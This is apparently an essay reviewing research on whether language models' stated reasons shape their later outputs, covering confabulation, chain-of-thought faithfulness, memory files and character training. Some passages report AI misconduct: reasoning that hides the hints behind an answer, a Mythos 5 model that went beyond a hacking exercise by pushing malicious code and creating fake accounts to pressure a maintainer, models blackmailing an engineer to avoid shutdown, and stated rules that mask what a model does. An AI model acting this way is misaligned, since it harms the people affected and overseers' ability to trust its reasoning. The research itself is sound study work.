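*Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* shows that a false belief about oneself can influence behaviour for months. Researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe this, although they had previously denied it. They then ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches, and were still doing so four months later.

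Participants avoided the food that they thought had made them ill. A person who says "I don't eat egg salad, it made me sick once" would be wrong about her past but right about why she avoids egg salad. But the researchers had supplied this belief; participants did not invent it to explain something they had already done. Avoiding a food that seems dangerous also requires no commitment to anyone.

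No study seems to have followed people over months to find out whether a reason they confabulated comes to guide what they do. Choice-blindness experiments do elicit confabulated reasons, but they measure ratings, or choices made within the hour. The studies that measure behaviour over weeks or months start with a label, a prediction or a suggestion from someone else rather than a confabulated reason.

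The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask people to choose between two coffees, swap the cups, and record the reasons people gave for preferring the one they had rejected. One person might say she liked it because it was less bitter. Over the next few months, the researchers could offer participants other coffees, some mild and some bitter, without reminding them of what they had said. A comparison group would also receive the wrong cup, but nobody would ask them to explain their choice. If people who had praised a mild flavour then chose mild coffees more often than the comparison group did, and people who had praised a strong flavour chose strong ones more often, the reasons they gave would have influenced their later choices. The reasons would have made no difference if everyone simply went back to the brand they thought they had chosen.

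## Whether a language model's stated reason governs what it writes next

The coffee experiment would take months with people, who might forget their reasons or guess what the researchers were testing. A similar experiment on a language model could take minutes, because the model's stated reason is text in its context. A researcher can delete or replace that text, run the model again from the same point and compare the results.

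### Four tests of a stated reason

Anything in the context can affect what a model writes next, even a stray remark about the weather. A reason that governs later outputs has to do more than that. It should pass four tests:

1. Deletion: if a researcher removes the reason and leaves the rest of the context alone, later outputs change.
2. Replacement: if the researcher substitutes a different reason, later outputs change to fit the new one.
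3. Scope: the reason affects new cases that it covers, and no others.
4. Pressure: the effect survives when a user objects without offering any new information.

Suppose a model helps a customer choose camping equipment and has a habit of picking whichever item comes first in the list, which it does 80 per cent of the time. It picks the first of two tents. When the customer asks why, it writes, "Because it's lighter." The tent is lighter, but its weight had no effect on the choice. The customer then describes two more tents. This time the first is cheaper and the second is lighter. The researcher runs the model many times with different versions of the earlier conversation, and gets these invented results:

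| What the context contains | Chance of picking the lighter tent |
|---|---|
| The first choice, with the reason deleted | 20% |
| The first choice and "Because it's lighter" | 65% |
| The first choice and "Because it's cheaper" | 8% |

With the reason deleted, the model mostly follows its habit. The original reason raises the model's rate of picking the lighter tent by 45 percentage points, to 65 per cent, so it passes the deletion test. It also passes the replacement test, because a reason about price makes the model less likely to pick that tent. The replacement test is needed because any extra sentence might have disturbed the habit. If "Because it comes in a nice bag" had also raised the rate to 65 per cent, the mention of weight would have been irrelevant.

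For the scope test, the customer might ask about sleeping bags for the same trip and then about armchairs for the living room. A reason about weight applies only to things the customer has to carry, so it should make the model favour the lighter sleeping bag but not the lighter armchair. If it favours both, the word "lighter" has probably just made the model more likely to favour light things in general.

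In the pressure test, the customer might say, "Really? I'd go for the other one," and ask the model to choose again. A fair comparison would include the same objection with the model's stated reason deleted, since the objection could affect the choice with or without it. If the customer adds that the lighter tent leaks, the model ought to change its pick, and doing so would not count against it.

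Even a reason that passed all four tests would be false about the first tent, just as Josephine's reason was false about her choice at the survey.

### Reasons written before the answer

The model chose the tent before it gave its reason, so the reason could influence only what came later. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length. That reasoning is in the context when the model answers, so it can help produce the answer it explains.

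A stated reason may also make no difference to what the model writes next. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions research on "Reasoning Theater", in which models settle on an answer early and go on producing reasoning for show. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. A reason can fail this standard and still govern later choices, as the one about the tent's weight did.

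Researchers can find out what a piece of reasoning contributes by cutting it off after a particular sentence, letting the model continue from there many times, and counting the answers. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses this method, called resampling, to study how a hint can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Resampling also shows that the deletion test can miss a reason that mattered, because the model may write the deleted sentence again in other words and give the same answer.

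### How models explain their own answers

Whether a model can be sincere is unclear, but models do produce something very like confabulation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimates the size of the answer, and another determines that it must end in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

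Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people but had to find its own way to do the arithmetic. Nisbett and Wilson explained the stocking shoppers' answers in much the same way.

The model's explanation could still become true of later sums. If a user asks it to add two long numbers and show its working, it will probably write out the units, the carried digit and the tens. Each step is then in the context and can help produce the next one. The model would then be carrying the 1 in its written working, although it did not carry a 1 at all when it added 36 and 59.

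Most research on faithfulness uses hints. A researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question, notes its answer, and asks again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint has almost certainly influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions the professor. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out the hint that had influenced them. They acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time.

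*Lie to Me* (2026) compares the reasoning that models write before answering with the answers that users see. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged a hint it had been given in 93.0 per cent of its reasoning but in none of its answers. For another model, Step-3.5-Flash, the figures were 97.8 and 3.0 per cent. The usual definition of confabulation requires the speaker to lack access to the facts. These omissions don't fit it, because the hint and the remarks about it were in the context when the models answered.

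The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. In the same study, a language model acting as judge rated 69.7 per cent of the reasoning as faithful, while a method that combined keyword patterns with another model gave 82.6 per cent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to judging faithfulness by whether the reasoning mentions the hint, because a model can mention a hint that had no influence, and its reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out one that did.

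This objection is fair, since the professor's opinion might lead a model to consider option C first and find a good argument for it, and that argument might then produce the answer. The written reasoning would be accurate but would leave out why the model had looked for that argument. A user deciding whether to trust the answer would still want to know about the professor's opinion.

### How an earlier answer affects later text

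Researchers noticed early on that a model's first words can commit it to a mistake. Suppose a user asks whether 10,007 is prime, and the model wrongly begins with "No". The model then has to continue from that answer, and may add that 10,007 is divisible by 7. If the user asks only whether 7 divides 10,007, the same model may correctly answer that it does not.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and supported it with at least one false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67 per cent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87 per cent, so the models could recognise as false many of the claims they had made to defend their answers. This is roughly a deletion test on the answer rather than the reason, since the models gave the answer first and then produced a reason to support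 it.

The pattern has persisted even as models have improved since 2023. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tracks successive factual claims in long answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, and in the largest, 2.85 times as likely. This is partly because a model that knows little about a topic will get many things wrong. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the figures fell to 1.08 and 1.71. Even these are correlations, since a model may know one part of a topic better than another. To show that one false claim causes the next, researchers would have to remove the first and let the model continue.

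*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) demonstrates this more cleanly with a game in which a model has to make a secret choice. If the model never writes its choice down, later questions can't retrieve one, because the context doesn't contain it. The researchers let the model select an option at random and put that selection into the record of the game. Its later preference matched the selection in about 99 per cent of runs.

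The model's explanations also matched whichever option it had happened to select. But when the researchers had supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the model gave that reason. The same question can therefore produce a real reason if the context contains one, and an invented reason if it doesn't. A user who sees only the explanation may be unable to tell which it is.

### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

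An essay contains many more reasons than a one-line answer. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the classic dissonance experiment for GPT-4o. In each of 150 separate runs, the model wrote an essay supporting Vladimir Putin, an essay opposing him, or an essay about the normal distribution in statistics. It then answered four questions about Putin on seven-point scales. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" based on its broad knowledge.

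GPT-4o nevertheless rated Putin 2.16 standard deviations more favourably after praising him, and 1.80 standard deviations less favourably after criticising him, than it did in the runs about statistics.

In 900 further runs, Lehr and colleagues either told the model which essay to write, or told it he could choose freely but one kind would be more useful to them. The shift after a favourable essay was 2.01 standard deviations under instruction and 2.75 with the apparent choice. After a critical essay, it was 1.37 under instruction and 1.83 with the apparent choice. The researchers had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o shows a "functional analog" of a human self, although they don't think it feels dissonance.

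GPT-4o fitted the textbook account of dissonance better than people did in the replication across 39 laboratories, where being free to refuse made almost no difference. GPT-4o's instructions closely followed those used in human experiments, which researchers have described in print for decades. A model trained on those descriptions may simply have learned what usually comes next in them.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey repeated the first of these studies three times and varied who wrote the essay. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay's slant even when the user had supplied the essay. They argue that all text in the context influences a model, so there is no need to suppose that GPT-4o has anything like a self. Lehr and colleagues answered in their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had claimed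 only that the model mimics human dissonance, and they offered new data against the critics' findings.

Cummins and colleagues are right that a shift in ratings is poor evidence of a self. But they did not repeat the study that varied choice, so their experiments do not explain the effect of choice. That effect may, as they suggest, be one of the many odd ways small changes in wording affect these models.

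A model's stated reasons can affect its later outputs only through the context, so it is no objection that the effect comes from there. The essay on statistics serves as a deletion test, and the opposite essay as a replacement test. The effect on GPT-4o's ratings passed both tests and persisted when GPT-4o was told to ignore the essay. But all the questions were about Putin, so they could not show whether the reasons had any influence of their own. If GPT-4o had praised him for bringing stability, a scope test would check whether it also raised its ratings of other leaders who had brought stability, but not of those who hadn't.

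### Whether it matters whose words they are

People don't feel bound by someone else's resolutions. Cummins and colleagues found that an essay can sway a language model no matter who wrote it, but other experiments suggest that a model's own words influence it more.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm to others. Each model answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not preferred. They sometimes falsely described this position as the model's previous answer, and sometimes as one that "some people think" is reasonable. They counted the model as adopting the position if it now gave that answer a higher probability than its original one.

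GPT-4o adopted the position 90 per cent of the time when the prompt called it the model's own earlier answer, and 29 per cent when it was only a suggestion. In a separate comparison, the figures were 91 per cent for a position credited to the model, 44 per cent for the user's and 17 per cent for another AI's. Further tests on four of the models traced the effect mainly to the word "your". *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran et al., 2025) reports a similar result. A model that could see its own earlier answer tended to stick to it, but seeing the answer made no significant difference when the researchers credited it to another model.

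These findings need not conflict with those of Cummins and colleagues. An essay contains arguments that could sway a model no matter who wrote them, whereas a model has little reason to trust a number on a scale apart from its source. Giving weight to one's own earlier answer is also less irrational than it may look, since that answer could be the result of careful thought.

The effect is much weaker in newer models. The five that Wang and Koch class as newer adopted an answer they had supposedly given earlier in 12 to 42 per cent of cases. This may be because newer models are better at telling their own words from words that someone else has attributed to them.

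Some models can, to a limited extent, use their earlier internal activity to judge whether they meant to write a word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into a model's answer as if the model had written it. In its next turn, the model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern of internal activity that represents bread to the model's processing of the text before the word, the model accepted "bread" as what it had meant to write. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most clearly.

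The word looked equally out of place both times, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its own earlier activity. Lindsey did not test whether a word the model disowned had less influence on what it wrote afterwards. If it does, the replacement test would be harder to interpret, because a model might ignore a substituted reason only because someone else wrote it. A researcher could avoid this problem by running the model many times and using a run in which it produced the other reason by itself.

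The ability is also crude. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added such patterns to large open models and found that the models could often detect that something unusual had happened without being able to identify the concept. Like the shoppers, they gave plausible answers instead, tending to guess common, concrete concepts such as "apple".

### Choice blindness and social pressure

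In Wang and Koch's experiments, the false report concerned an answer that was no longer in the context. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, made the task easier by keeping the model's real choice in the context. Fifteen models each read two replies to a user, picked the better one and explained why. Wu then thanked each model for preferring the reply it had rejected and asked what made that reply stronger.

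Nine models accepted the false report in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six did so in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent. Fifty people doing a similar task missed 91 per cent of the swaps, but they couldn't look back at what they had chosen.

In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had picked the second reply and criticised the first as unhelpful and repetitive. After the false report, it praised the first reply as direct and called the second confusing, even though its original reasons were still in the context a few lines above. Models were generally more likely to accept a false report when their original preference was weak.

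Wu also ran a version in which the models stated only their choice, without a reason. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false report 51.7 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six still rejected almost every false report. So writing a reason helps some models stick to their choice, which is a partial success on the deletion test.

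Wu regards this as shallow text matching rather than real self-monitoring. That seems right, but consulting a record can still help keep a model consistent, as a journal helps a person with a bad memory. However, a model that depends on the record won't be able to keep to its choice once the record is gone.

The models did much worse when Wu reported their choice correctly but added that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model gave up its choice 91.4 per cent of the time. This is a clear failure of the pressure test, because the user had offered an opinion and no argument. Models that had correctly insisted on what they chose a moment earlier then abandoned it to agree with the user.

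After a model had adopted a planted position, Wang and Koch applied a different kind of pressure by arguing for its original answer. In seven of the eight models, between 26 and 47 per cent of the planted positions survived. These figures may overstate how well the positions held up, because the prompt that contained the argument also repeated the planted position. How the researchers had first described the position made no detectable difference to whether it survived, although the word "your" had made models more likely to adopt it.

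Both studies measured whether a model keeps a choice or position. Neither offered the models new cases to which their reasons would apply.

### Gaps between words and actions

Personality questionnaires come closer to the scope test, because a trait such as caution should show in many situations. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares models' answers to these questionnaires with their behaviour in other tasks. The answers did not reliably predict the behaviour. Telling a model to adopt a particular personality changed its answers in the expected direction but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour.

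The poor predictions are not very surprising, because a model's answers can't affect what it does in the other task if they are no longer in its context when it starts. The instructions are more informative, because a model that has them in its context and describes itself accordingly might still act much as before. But someone else wrote those instructions, which described a character without giving a reason for any particular choice.

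A case from July 2026 had more serious consequences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

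Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

If the belief that its targets weren't real governed the model's attacks, convincing it that they were real should make attacks rarer. If the attacks continued at the same rate, the justification would look more like an excuse for something the model was going to do anyway. Researchers could also delete the justification from the written reasoning and resample what followed. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make models harder to monitor, since someone reading the reasoning might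 believe them.

Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In this respect it resembles Juliet, who argues for equality and then marks black students down. But Juliet might remember her principles while she is grading, whereas an answer that a model gives in a separate conversation is not in its context when it acts, so the answer cannot restrain it. A researcher could copy the answer into the context before the attack and test whether it helps. Otherwise, any agreement between what a model says in one conversation and what it does in another has to come from its weights.

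## How a model's self-description can outlast a conversation

The model that recommended a tent "because it's lighter" will have no trace of that remark in its next conversation unless something carries it over. The remark can be saved in a file that the model reads later, or a developer can train the model on it, which changes the model's weights.

### Notes for a later conversation

Many AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, now keep memory files. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent to write down its decisions, opinions and lessons in files, because "mental notes" do not survive a restart. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent keeps one file for events and another for general knowledge. According to the instructions, a memory file is meant to guide future behaviour,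 and the agent should imagine its future self reading it.

Suppose the camping model writes "I recommend light equipment" in a file and reads this note a week later, before comparing two rucksacks. The note is then in the context, so it can affect the choice just as a reason given a minute earlier could. A researcher could run the same four tests by editing the file. But the note doesn't record that the model had picked the first tent in the list, so nothing in the later conversation would reveal that the model invented its reason.

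*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies a similar problem with claims that come from users. An agent talks to a user who makes a claim, then starts a second conversation with only the notes it chose to write in the first. The benchmark has 1,600 tasks and measures how often the agent writes down a claim it has accepted and relies on it later. An agent could also write down a reason it invented for its own behavior and rely on that in later conversations.

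A model won't necessarily act on a note. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an agent that remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing, and *Nautilus Compass* (2026) argues that such failures are systematic over long sessions. Repeated summarising can also change how strong a stored preference appears to be, according to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), so "I slightly prefer lighter tents" might eventually become "I always recommend the lightest tent".

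### The training loop

After training, a description can affect a model's choices without appearing in the context at all. The process has five steps:

1. The model or its developer writes a description, such as "I recommend the lighter item".
2. The developer turns it into training text. This could be a set of examples in which the model picks the lighter of two items, or articles about a model that favours light equipment.
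3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce text like this.
4. The developer offers the model new pairs of items, with no description in the context, and counts its choices.
5. The developer asks the model to describe itself again and compares the answer with those choices.

Suppose the camping model now picks the lighter item 90 per cent of the time, wherever it comes in the list, and still says that it favours light equipment. Its description has become true, just as Josephine's became true when she started buying the pattern. If the model instead mentions lightness more often than before but still picks the first item, training has changed only what it says. It might also start to say, "I tend to pick whatever comes first," which would be accurate but would correspond to downward self-regulation.

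### Making conduct fit the explanation

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe an early method aimed at the upward direction in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*. Their starting example is a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, and then says that penguins can't. They had GPT-4 write related questions and Claude 2 answer them as the original explanation implied. They then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on the results, training it further on a small, specialised set of examples.

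They measured how often the model's answers to related questions matched what a reader would expect from its explanation, using another language model as the reader. The average rose from 66.7 to 73.3 per cent on the four training datasets and from 76.1 to 79.4 per cent on seven others, so the effect was modest but extended to new questions.

The explanations were about matters such as birds and medicine, not about the model itself. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether an explanation had produced the original answer, so nobody knows how many of them were confabulated. A model can also become consistent with a false explanation, as when it learns to say that penguins can fly. Average accuracy rose slightly, but when Llama 2 wrote its own training examples for one dataset, it became more consistent and less accurate. Some of the improvement in consistency also came from more careful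 explanations, which placed fewer constraints on the model's other answers.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) use two kinds of training to bring a model's self-descriptions and behaviour into agreement. They ask Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to write a rule for how it handles a type of request, and separately give it a request of that type. The same model, playing eight judges with different ethical outlooks, then decides whether the response follows the rule. Behaviour training rewards responses that fit the rule, while explanation training rewards rules that fit the responses.

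Here the model writes the description, and it is often false. Llama said it would not respond to requests that invoked discrimination, then complied when a user asked for an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. After behaviour training, attempts to get harmful answers from it on a standard safety test succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, down from 15.0 per cent, though it also refused 10 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. Its responses fitted its rules better even for two categories of request that the researchers had left out of training. This looks very much like a model coming to behave in line with a confabulated self-description.

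Pres and colleagues also trained a comparison model by rewarding responses that the judge would endorse, without showing the judge any stated rule. An outside model then read each model's rules and wrote requests that the model should refuse under them. The model trained on its own rules refused 62 per cent of these requests, and the comparison model refused a slightly higher share. Training a model on its own rules may therefore have added little to a general push towards safer answers.

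The rules also remained a poor guide to what the model would do. Another model predicted its responses to borderline requests less accurately with the rules than without them. Pres and colleagues suggest that the rules were still vague, so different readers could disagree about what they required. People can also easily believe they have kept a vague resolution, whether or not others would agree.

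### Whether self-descriptions keep up with conduct

The last step of the loop is useful only if a model's self-description changes when its behaviour does. Jan Betley and colleagues tested this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that they found fine-tuning a model on risky choices can lead it to describe itself as risk-seeking. The model produced this description itself, and it was broadly true. But its behaviour had changed first, so the case resembles a person noticing what she has been doing more than a person acting to fit what she has said about herself.

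Later work is consistent with this. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them so, and that their ratings fell again after researchers retrained them to behave well. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained a model to make choices for 100 characters with particular preferences. Its reports of those preferences eventually scored 0.83 for faithfulness, although the researchers had not trained it to report them.

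Such reports can be right about the behaviour but wrong about when it occurs. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that models often correctly described what they had learned to do but invented a trigger for it, such as a user greeting them in Spanish. Josephine's sister made a similar mistake. She did like the pattern, but she was wrong about why she had picked it that day.

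The self-descriptions of models without special training of this kind seem to be much less accurate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behavior in nine sets of tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04). Giving them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions were just as accurate when the researchers asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do (0.28).

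Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting their behaviour, but the training also changed it, so a model could end up partly describing how it behaved before training. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed about five times as much as Gemma-4-31B's. A developer could measure the new behaviour, train the model on that, and repeat in the hope of reaching a fixed point, a description that stays true after the model has learned it. Gemma was close to a fixed point after one round.

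The skill the models learned was also narrow. *Looking Inward* (2024) had shown that models can learn to predict properties of their own answers, and that they adapt these predictions when researchers change the models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama similar training, and its accuracy at predicting its answers to single prompts rose from 46 to 74 per cent. Its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved, which suggests that the two tasks require different skills.

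### Characters written by someone else

Developers usually decide what character a model should have and train it accordingly, rather than waiting for it to describe itself. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, show that a small amount of this training can have broad effects. They had GPT-4o write 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believes they are incapable. They did the same for five other beliefs, including that one is capable. The reactions hardly ever stated the belief outright.

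The researchers trained ten models on one belief at a time, then gave them a questionnaire about other situations. The models chose responses that expressed the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, even on subjects the training had not covered, such as how they would cope with a problem. In an unrelated quiz, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" models on factual questions that both could answer correctly. Without that option, the two groups got about the same number right.

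These self-descriptions were fictional, and the one about being incapable was misleading, since those models knew as much as the others. They still acted as if they knew less, rather like Lecky's bad speller. The shift on the questionnaire shrank but persisted when the researchers told the models they were assistants instead of people talking to a counsellor. But much of the shift also appeared when the training text attributed the same thoughts to someone called Sam. The models seem to have learned a way of reacting that they applied to people in general, not only a view of themselves. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the shift would survive contrary evidence.

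Companies do this on purpose and call it character training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three open models 11 characters, from humorous to malevolent, using machine-written text that included introspection. They examined the models' revealed preferences rather than relying on their self-descriptions, and found broad changes.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic intends Claude to have. Anthropic published it in January and uses it in training. The document lists "several Claude models" among its authors. It isn't a confabulation, because it describes what Anthropic intends, although parts of it could be false of a particular model until training makes them true.

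In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of bringing this about. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, worked just as well.

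In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The stories were not about blackmail, but the training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, so its effect clearly reached new situations. It is harder to tell how much the reasons themselves contributed, because the model wrote the more thoughtful responses under extra instructions and they may have been better in other ways too. A developer had also selected these reasons as good ones, whereas Priya and Josephine came up with theirs to explain a choice they had already made.

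### Attaching a reason to bad behaviour

A description can also limit what a model learns from its own acts. Models trained on insecure code sometimes become malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers added a line such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompt during this training and removed it afterwards. The model was then hardly ever malicious in unrelated conversations with ordinary prompts.

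A second paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), includes a simpler test. The researchers trained a model on responses that were both playful and brief, while asking it to be brief. Without that request, the trained model was almost as playful as it would have been after ordinary training, but it had learned hardly any of the brevity.

The likely explanation is that the added line already makes the unwanted behaviour probable, so the weights don't have to change much to produce it, and the changes that do occur are tied to that line. Similarly, a person who says "I only did it because they told me to" gives others no reason to expect her to do it again when she is free to choose. In the large dissonance replication, people's attitudes changed almost as much when they acted under instruction as when they chose freely, but instruction does seem to limit what these models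 learn.

The researchers made up these lines rather than taking them from a model's own account. The lines still affected how the model behaved in new situations, because it learned different things from the same code depending on the description that came with it. But the protection is incomplete. The prompt "You are evil" easily brings the malice back, and even "You write insecure code" does so to some degree.

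### Descriptions of AI that come true

Models also learn about AI from text that nobody wrote to train them, including science fiction and warnings about dangerous machines. If a model behaves the way this text says AI systems behave, the description is self-fulfilling. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They then asked the models thousands of questions, each with one good and one bad option, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to one's own.

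A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time. Adding machine-written documents about badly behaved AI systems raised this to 51 per cent, and adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9 per cent. On 1,503 questions that the researchers had not used to write any of the documents, the documents about well-behaved systems reduced bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent, while those about badly behaved systems made no difference.

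Tice and colleagues then trained all the models to be helpful assistants. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about good AI systems chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about bad AI systems now also did better than the ordinary model. The evidence that models come to match flattering descriptions of AI is therefore stronger than the evidence for the more familiar worry that they come to match frightening ones. However, all these tests were multiple-choice questions, and picking an option about what an AI should do is close to saying what one would do.

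### When only the words change

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used a task in which a model's words and conduct can differ. They trained a model on invented documents about AI dispatchers who assign crews to trading voyages. The dispatchers follow a charter that shares out the work by rules and ignores price. The researchers then gave the model 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the charter and the lowest price later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

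The researchers repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. Yet it discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as the first model did, so someone who had only talked to the two models could not have told which one would follow it. In a related experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then picked the cheaper crew.

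A few examples of conduct can apparently influence a model more than a great deal of description, but the charter documents did have some effect beyond that of the examples. For two rules that the later examples never demonstrated, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in one model, but only from 26 to 37 per cent in another. Both increases were smaller when the researchers also removed demonstrations of those rules from the documents.

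Kutasov and colleagues also worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Among their experimental models, those that recalled it better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But the models' answers still depended on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

More general evidence suggests that training can improve how a model describes itself without affecting much else. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' accounts of themselves barely matched how people rated their behaviour. It suggests that training may teach models to present themselves as helpful assistants without making them behave that way. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* reports a similar gap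 when researchers strengthened patterns of internal activity derived from descriptions of character. This changed what models said about their attitude to risk, but almost never what they chose.

In these cases, someone can still find the gap between what the model says about itself and what it does. Explanation training can remove that gap without changing the conduct. In one of Pres and colleagues' examples, a user asks the model to read university applications and point out minority candidates who might struggle with the university's "traditional values". The original model offers to help, although its stated rule forbids promoting discrimination. After explanation training it still offers to help, but its stated rule now forbids suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the exact addresses of public figures. The judges' score for consistency rises from zero to the maximum.

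The new rule is more accurate, and people can use it to make better predictions. The outside model wrote requests that the model should refuse under its stated rules, and the model refused 92 per cent of them after explanation training, up from 36 per cent. A developer might also notice that discrimination was missing from the list and do something about it. But a user who sees only the new rule could easily take it for a sign of caution. Pres and colleagues also found that models tended to drift towards saying "be safe" about every kind of request, which is consistent with almost any behaviour, so the researchers had to ask for specific criteria.

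A higher consistency score therefore doesn't show whether training changed the model's words or its conduct. A developer can find out by saving the original rule and checking the new responses against it. In the admissions case, the model trained on behaviour would pass because it refused to single out the minority candidates, while the model trained on explanations would fail because it was still willing to read their statements for signs of "cultural fit".

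## What a language model would need in order to make a commitment

Pres and colleagues questioned a model about university admissions. After training, it refused to single out minority candidates, as its own rule required. A well-written character in a novel similarly keeps their word, and nobody thinks the character has made a commitment. A sceptic can say that the model, too, is only continuing a text consistently.

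The fact that a language model works by continuing text can't by itself settle whether it can make a commitment. It does everything that way, just as people do everything, including keeping promises, with the help of nerve cells. McGeer's contrast between people and squirrels is more useful. To regulate itself as people do and squirrels don't, a model would have to treat its own stated reasons as standards it might fail to meet.

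### Habits and commitments

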